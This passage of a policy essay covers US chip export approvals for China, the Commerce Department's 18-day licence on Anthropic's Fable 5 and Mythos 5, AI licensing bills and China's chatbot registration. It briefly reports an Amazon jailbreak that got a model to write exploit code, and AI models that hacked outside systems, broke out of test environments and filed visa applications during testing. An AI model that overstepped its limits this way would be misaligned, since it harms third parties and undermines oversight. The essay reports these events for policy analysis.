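The published records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In December 2026, BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) still described H200 sales as minimal because both Washington and Beijing control the flow of chips.

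An exporter with an American licence must still arrange the testing, pay the tariff and stay within the ratio. China has its own reasons to keep the chips out. It wants Huawei and other domestic manufacturers to win the orders, and it does not want to rely on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In December 2025, days after Trump announced he would allow H200 sales, the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

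China's resistance weakens Lutnick's argument, because Beijing was trying to avoid the dependence he hoped to create. It also makes the small number of deliveries a poor measure of how strict the American licence was. BIS had already cleared the 580,000 H200s, so if Beijing changed its mind, Nvidia could ship them without a new licence unless BIS revoked the existing ones.

### Tighter rules in November 2026

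Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. They rented computing power from data centres abroad, which the export rules generally allowed. Dong notes that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained AI models on Oracle's cloud in the United States.

BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, with linked data centres counted together. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned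 buyers, because it suspected that chips were passing through those countries to China.

The rule followed a scandal over Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 as part of an inquiry into firms suspected of diverting chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and the latest sign of the scandal's influence on policy. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since officials could hardly have drafted such a technical rule in a few days.

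Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule mentions no change to the January policy on direct sales. A company in China could therefore still buy H200s under case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore faced a presumption of denial. The stricter approach may not last either. Two weeks later, Trump was playing down the limits on exporting Blackwell chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*).

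### Money or politics?

Huang testified under oath to members of two House committees on 1 December 2026. He said that Trump first asked for 50% of the H200 proceeds, that Huang suggested 15%, and that Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%. Asked about Blackwell chips, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same charge. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the testimony showed how far the administration had put national security "up for sale".

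The payments are small for a national government. The table uses an assumed price of $30,000 per H200 and compares the payments with federal receipts of about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025.

| Chips sold to China | Payment at 25% | Share of a year's federal receipts |
|---|---|---|
| One in twenty of the approved H200s (29,000) | $218 million | 0.004% |
| All 580,000 approved H200s | $4.35 billion | 0.08% |
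| $100 billion of chips a year, Huang's estimate of the Chinese market | $25 billion | 0.5% |

Payments of $4.35 billion would equal about seven hours of federal revenue, and with H200 sales minimal, actual payments must have been far lower. The Tax Policy Center had predicted that such a levy would raise little money and warned that companies would use political influence to win exceptions their competitors could not get.

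The order of events also suggests that revenue was not the main motive. The administration agreed to H20 sales in July 2025, during talks about rare earths, and announced the payment in August. Trump and Huang may have discussed money privately before then, but the public explanation in July was about trade. The November rule is weaker evidence either way. It put security ahead of some chip sales, but Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips may buy licensed H200s instead, which would raise tariff revenue.

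Trade talks, lobbying by Nvidia and a belief in selling American technology probably explain most of the change. The payment seems to have mattered more as a political argument, because it let the president present a concession to China as a good deal for taxpayers. According to a Congressional Research Service overview, some former officials are concerned because the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to trade security controls for other benefits. It will be harder for the United States to insist that future approvals can't be bought now that it has accepted payment for one.

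The payment could become a stronger motive for allowing sales if they grew. A 25% charge on a $100 billion market would raise almost six times as much as the charge on all the approved H200s, and each Blackwell chip would bring in more than an H200. An official who wanted to stop sales at that level would have to explain how to replace the money.

### A government shareholding in Nvidia

Trump has also considered taking a stake in Nvidia. He told the New York Post in early December that he had thought, "maybe I should do it". Semafor, a news site, reported that White House officials considered the idea serious but that Trump had not yet raised it with the company. The government already owned about a tenth of Intel, another American chipmaker, after converting subsidies into shares in August 2025.

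A shareholding would create a wider conflict of interest than a revenue share. If the government owned 10% of Nvidia, a licence that added $50 billion to the company's market value would make the government's stake worth $5 billion more. The gain would not depend on a tariff, so neither the ban on licence fees nor the Export Clause would clearly apply. The government would also have a financial interest in every other rule that affected Nvidia's value. In India, the state owns a large stake in Vodafone Idea, which has made it costly to enforce the company's licences.

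If the government owned a stake in an AI developer, it could face a similar conflict of interest over frontier AI licences. It would profit when the developer released a successful model, and might also be deciding whether that model was safe to release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could legislate on how far revenue or ownership should influence export decisions.

### Bills to take the decision away from the president

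Congress can stop a chip licence today only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid licences to sell certain chips to China and other named countries unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution, so inaction would block a sale instead of letting it proceed. The satellite controls of 1999 similarly lasted because only Congress could relax them. But the bill would slow decisions on routine sales and leave them to legislators, who know less about chips than BIS does.

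Other proposals would leave the decision with BIS but add conditions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The GAIN AI Act would have made manufacturers offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law. The BIS rule of January 2026 has a milder version of this priority for American buyers, requiring exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones.

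Pressure for a law grew after Huang's testimony. On 3 December he told a public Senate hearing about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, and senators from both parties said that chip smuggling had put national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The next day Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that Congress must pass export control legislation before the end of the year (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The annual defence bill is an obvious place for chip controls. Congress used it for the computer rules of 1997, and a president who vetoed it over chips would also hold up the law authorising military pay and programmes.

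## Government approval of AI models in the United States and China

The 2018 export act lets the Commerce Department license chips, and in June 2026 the department used it to license AI models too. It told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, then withdrew the requirement 18 days later. No American statute requires developers to get approval before they release a model, but that summer two leading developers held back models until officials agreed to their release. Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public.

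### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was unusually good at hacking. White House officials prepared an executive order on reviewing such models, but Trump at first rejected it. A source told Lawfare that the president "just hates regulation". Lawfare also describes warnings that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice, slow American developers and give China the lead.

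On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. The earlier draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final order cut this to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called this probably a good change because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process.

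1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early.

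Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and a later clause preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws, so Commerce kept its export powers.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but created something a mandatory system would need, a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. The test is secret, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies and that nobody outside government will get to comment on the criteria.

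Agencies must also carry out the order with their existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Treasury had not specifically asked for funds to run the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order required it to create. The research service also noted that a major developer could decline to take part, which would leave a gap in coverage.

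### The letter to Anthropic

A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

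The government learned of Amazon's report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico, as cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and those it employed. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

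Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases, because every safeguard in use has some weakness.

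Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. Exporters normally learn from published rules whether a sale needs a licence. In an is-informed letter, Commerce privately tells one company that a particular kind of sale now needs one, usually because it suspects that the goods would end up in a weapons programme or with a foreign military. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that a broader public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it covered foreign nationals everywhere rather than a few suspect customers.

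### Is a chatbot's reply an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

- The 2018 export act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Commerce's own regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

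Both grounds have weaknesses. The regulation on military intelligence concerns listed countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the other ground in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the consultation and public notice that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria.

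It was not even clear that Anthropic had exported anything. People who use Fable send prompts to a data centre and get answers back, but the model's weights stay there. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that remote use of software was not an export, and the opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule covered only some models' weights, not the use of a model over the internet.

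The government relied on the idea of a "deemed export" for foreign nationals inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the company must actually release the technology, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

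The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on its replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay finds the argument weak because the export rules already address a similar risk in ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That theory would avoid the question of release, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

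Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export act. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

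No court ruled on that question. Few lawsuits reach a ruling within 18 days, so Commerce could send another such letter without having defended the first in court.

### How the licence ended

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), on 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, along with their foreign employees, from the licence for Mythos 5. He did so because Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos again, but Fable stayed off the market.

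Four days later Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, his letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

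In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also offered staff for joint research and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. Anthropic was already doing some of this work.

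Anthropic's offer of computing power could weaken the government's position. If the government comes to rely on this voluntary contribution, its ability to test Anthropic's models will depend partly on the company's goodwill. Reactor owners also pay for their own oversight, but their fees are compulsory.

It is also unclear how much danger the licence averted. When Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns, so officials may have known of something worse. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers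 objected that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It showed the model to the government first and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

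OpenAI therefore delayed its full release by about 12 days, even though the government had not required it to get a licence. It presumably had Anthropic's experience in mind. A company that refuses such a request risks a letter that shuts off its product overnight, whereas a short delay does it relatively little harm.

The agencies were due to finish designing the voluntary review by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials met companies the next day to discuss it. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer that took part could still share its models with foreign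 governments.

### The September accord

The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is its preferred term for AI), a one-page public agreement with no legal force. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

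The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord's text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but does not specify what they might contain.

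Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that follows up the accord. The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, an incident a State Department spokesman described in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, giving it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks and began planning an incident-reporting system, but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

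The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies accepted the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
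| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits. Each company will also hire its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client that can hire someone else. The pledges remain voluntary, so an auditor who finds a serious problem has no legal power to delay a model's release.

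### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, and it has shown what can happen to a company that resists. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, has also described a licensing system without published rules. He and Conner agree on this even though Conner's organisation usually opposes Trump. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the government shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of an order it described as voluntary.

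The administration says participation is voluntary, and it can cite the disclaimer in its order. That position is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, when he lifted the controls, that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic needed a licence in the strict sense for the 18 days that Lutnick's letter was in force, because giving foreign nationals access without one was illegal. OpenAI's delay is a less clear case, since no public order made a wider release unlawful. Conner's label fits it only if refusing to delay would have brought a similar letter. That seems likely enough for a cautious company to act on, but nobody has tested it. A developer with less to lose, or a new administration with other priorities, might behave differently.

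Conner worries most about abuse. With no published rules, he argues, a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, hold back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in, or secretly demand changes to what a model may say. He does not allege that any of this has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. That history makes it hard for outsiders to tell a security decision from a punishment. Conner concedes that restricting the models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

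On the day of the letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would benefit Anthropic, which had lost sales while its competitors' models stayed available. They would also help the government show other developers that it had not singled out a company it disliked.

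### Emergency power or bargaining chip?

The June episode can be read as a success for the government. Anthropic had resisted a request to withdraw Fable, but obeyed the letter within hours. The government got a repaired safeguard, promises of early access to future models, and a threat it can use again. It also recalled a model already on sale, which would be difficult for a regulator that first had to give the developer a fair hearing. Emergency powers should be temporary, so this one's short duration is not in itself a sign of failure.

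But it can also look as if the government bargained the licence away. Commerce is not known to have granted or refused any application for either model. It first exempted a list of named organisations, then cancelled the requirement in return for promises, some of them vague. Unlike Nvidia, which agreed to pay for its chip licences, Anthropic does not appear to have paid any money, but the regulator still negotiated with one company. Both sides wanted the licence requirement to end. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models. The administration wanted American AI to lead the world, and some European lawmakers were already citing the "kill switch" as a reason to rely less on American technology.

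The strongest evidence for the government's power is how quickly Anthropic complied. It is much harder to tell whether officials judged the model well, because they never published a standard it had to meet. The new classifier may have removed a real danger, or the model may have posed little danger without it. Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks that would have helped. It considers how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would apparently score low on at least the first two, because weaker models could do the same work and the researchers had unlocked only a narrow ability. If a government agreed to such a scale in advance, it would find it harder to restrict a model over a minor flaw, or to accept promises in exchange for releasing a model with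 a major one.

The government's later behaviour suggests that it prefers agreements to licences. After OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems, its public response was the September accord. An export licence would have been a poor tool there, since it controls who may use a model rather than what the model does during a developer's own tests. Commerce may also have sent other letters, because is-informed letters are private. This one is public because Anthropic announced it.

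### Registration in China

China's system grew out of its controls on online speech. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI. Chinese companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and critics said that nobody could meet some of the requirements, such as guaranteeing that all of a model's training data was true. In July the agency and six other government bodies, including the national economic planning agency, adopted a softer version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

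| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Adopted rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Services offered to the public in China; research and internal use exempt |
| Security review | Every such service | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to improve it |
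| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Correct the problem promptly and report it |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Requirement dropped |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No separate fines; other laws apply, and officials can suspend a service |

The rules took effect on 15 August 2023. In practice almost any public chatbot can influence opinion, so most need to register.

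1. The company tests its service against a published technical standard and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the internet regulator's provincial office, with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the application and may test the service itself.
4. The national regulator makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services it has accepted.

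Officials call this filing or registration, but it works as a licence because a company that needs it cannot lawfully launch without it. The regulator can also delay an application by asking for more changes.

The technical standard, issued in February 2024, includes numerical pass marks. A company must put at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, which discourages companies from building models that refuse almost everything. Chinese developers know these marks before they apply, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified. But meeting the marks does not guarantee approval, and political sensitivities can change faster than a published standard.

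Baidu, a large search company, opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and the total passed 500 in the summer of 2025. The regulator does not publish refusals, so the growing list could mean either that reviews are lenient or that companies keep changing their models until they pass.

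Officials have since made registration easier for companies that build apps on another company's registered model. These companies can use a simpler procedure with their local office, because the national regulator has already reviewed the model. The government also dropped a broad AI law from its legislative plan in 2025, after listing it in the two previous years. But since September 2025, it has also required providers to label AI-generated content.

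The timing of the main concessions probably helped China's system last. Before the rules took effect, Chinese officials removed the requirements that companies found impossible to meet, so companies had less reason to fight the rules afterwards. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, imposed its licence on Anthropic without warning and had to negotiate while customers waited. The Chinese leadership also wants control over political speech for its own sake and does not depend on a later government to value it. It has no obvious reason to give up that control for revenue or faster growth.

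Registration screens much less for the dangers that worried American officials in June. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks for companies to test for, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. A Chinese developer can also train a powerful model, use it internally and publish its weights without registering it. People abroad can then download and run the model without approval from Beijing or Washington.

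## Bills in Congress for a statutory AI licence

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers of advanced AI models to get federal approval before each release. He announced the bill in a press release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and compares it with two House bills, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only MONITOR would require approval for every release.

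### From disclosure to permission

The earliest of the 2026 proposals, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act that circulated in June, relied on disclosure and audits. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI would have licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to check the leading developers, but the models themselves would not have needed a licence.

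On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. Its main duties, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, would require developers to register with the government, publish a safety framework, undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents quickly. The commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

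By September, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, senators were considering going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a negotiators' draft that would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Another group of lawmakers, including Senator Bernie Sanders, unveiled legislation on 23 September that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) pairs such a ban with permits under a new department. No official can sell exceptions to a complete ban, but its effect would depend mostly on how superintelligence is defined, and developers would lobby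 over which systems fall just short of the definition.

| Bill | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents and, if large enough, undergo outside audits | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | No new ones on the subjects it covers |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Meet a duty of care | Federal government | Overridden |
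| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Undergo independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Federal government | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meet government standards and pass government tests before using a model internally or releasing it | Commerce secretary | Kept |
| MONITOR Act, December | Undergo independent evaluation and get approval before release | Federal government, by withholding approval | Kept |

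Although only MONITOR would create a full licence, Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three newest bills. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and apply its tests before a company used a model internally. Approval at release comes too late to prevent accidents during development. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's three sponsors, raised this concern in arguing for the bill, saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

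SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much the developer puts into building them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. No other bill addresses the pace of development directly. But CAISI could presumably raise its own limits, as presidents raised the computer thresholds of the 1990s, and every developer held back by a limit would ask it to.

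SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Victims would then have a financial reason to sue a developer even if the regulator had grown lenient. But they could sue only after the harm had happened, and could win only if a court could trace it to a particular model.

### Who controls the regulator

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge, a new under secretary for AI security, without a Senate vote. Unless a statute provides otherwise, whoever appoints a federal official can usually dismiss that official too. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will.

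A licensing office in the Commerce Department would have a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because Commerce also promotes American exports. A single-purpose AI department would avoid some of that conflict, but the president could dismiss its head as easily as the Commerce secretary. An independent commission would offer less protection than it once would have, because the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to remove commissioners.

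The government would collect fines under the July bill only when a company broke the rules, so the fines would not give it a financial stake in approvals. Federal fines normally go to the Treasury. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day, and says state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the bill alongside the U.S. Attorney General. PolicyRisk gives a maximum of $10 million for defying an emergency order, plus possible criminal charges.

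These amounts are small for the companies concerned. The July bill reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in yearly revenue, or $13.7 million a day. A $10 million fine is less than 18 hours of revenue for such a company. If that maximum applied only once per order, a company could pay up to $365 million for a year-long reporting failure, far more than for disobeying an order. The threat of prosecution would probably push executives to obey an emergency order more than the fine would.

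### An application under the MONITOR Act

Suppose a developer applies under MONITOR to release a model. An independent verification organisation tests the model and finds that it can break into a company's network without human help. The regulator wants this fixed before release, which will take three months. The president wants the model released within a week because a Chinese competitor is about to launch one.

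1. The developer has to wait, since releasing the model without approval would be illegal. A president cannot suspend a statute by announcement, so encouragement from the White House would not protect the company.
2. The regulator withholds approval and records its reasons, including the test results.
3. The president tells the commerce secretary to get the application approved. If the secretary or the regulator refuses, the president can replace the secretary, and the new secretary can overrule or replace the regulator.
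4. The new official approves the model, and the developer releases it legally.
5. Someone who objects can sue. A federal court can overturn an agency's decision if the agency ignored important evidence, and the regulator's written objection would be strong evidence. But the person suing must show a specific injury, and the developer, which has the clearest standing, is content.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the general law on federal agencies, which Congress can override in a particular statute. Congress could have the regulator rather than the secretary sign each approval, require publication of the test results before a release, or specify who may sue. A president could still get his way under any of these changes, but he would have to overrule the experts in public, which is harder than making a phone call.

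Exemptions and deadlines could matter more than the power to dismiss people. If a licensing statute allowed a waiver in the national interest, the president could skip step 3, much as presidents in the 1990s cleared individual satellites for launch in China. A deadline might also help him. Under the 1997 computer law, an exporter could go ahead if no department objected within ten days. With a similar rule for AI models, a president could leave the regulator's post vacant and let applications succeed by default. If a missed deadline instead meant refusal, a neglected agency would block good models along with bad ones, and developers would soon demand repeal.

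If the president instead wanted to hold back a model that had passed its tests, perhaps because he disliked the company, the developer could sue over the refusal or unreasonable delay. It would have a clear injury and plenty of money for lawyers. Courts would therefore restrain an overly strict regulator more reliably than a lenient one.

### What happens to state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject. The June draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected that "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts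 urging Trahan to oppose the override.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, explains that the July bill narrowed the override to new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. Another LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, counts California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that could be overridden. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the remaining override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers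 to report violations.

Obernolte and his co-sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. This concern has some force for frontier models, because a developer usually offers the same model nationwide. A state with a large market could in practice set the rule for everyone, and a model with federal approval might still be illegal to offer in California. But state laws are also a fallback if a president weakens the federal licence. States that had kept their powers could still demand tests and reports, whereas if federal law had overridden state laws, developers would face only the weakened federal rules.

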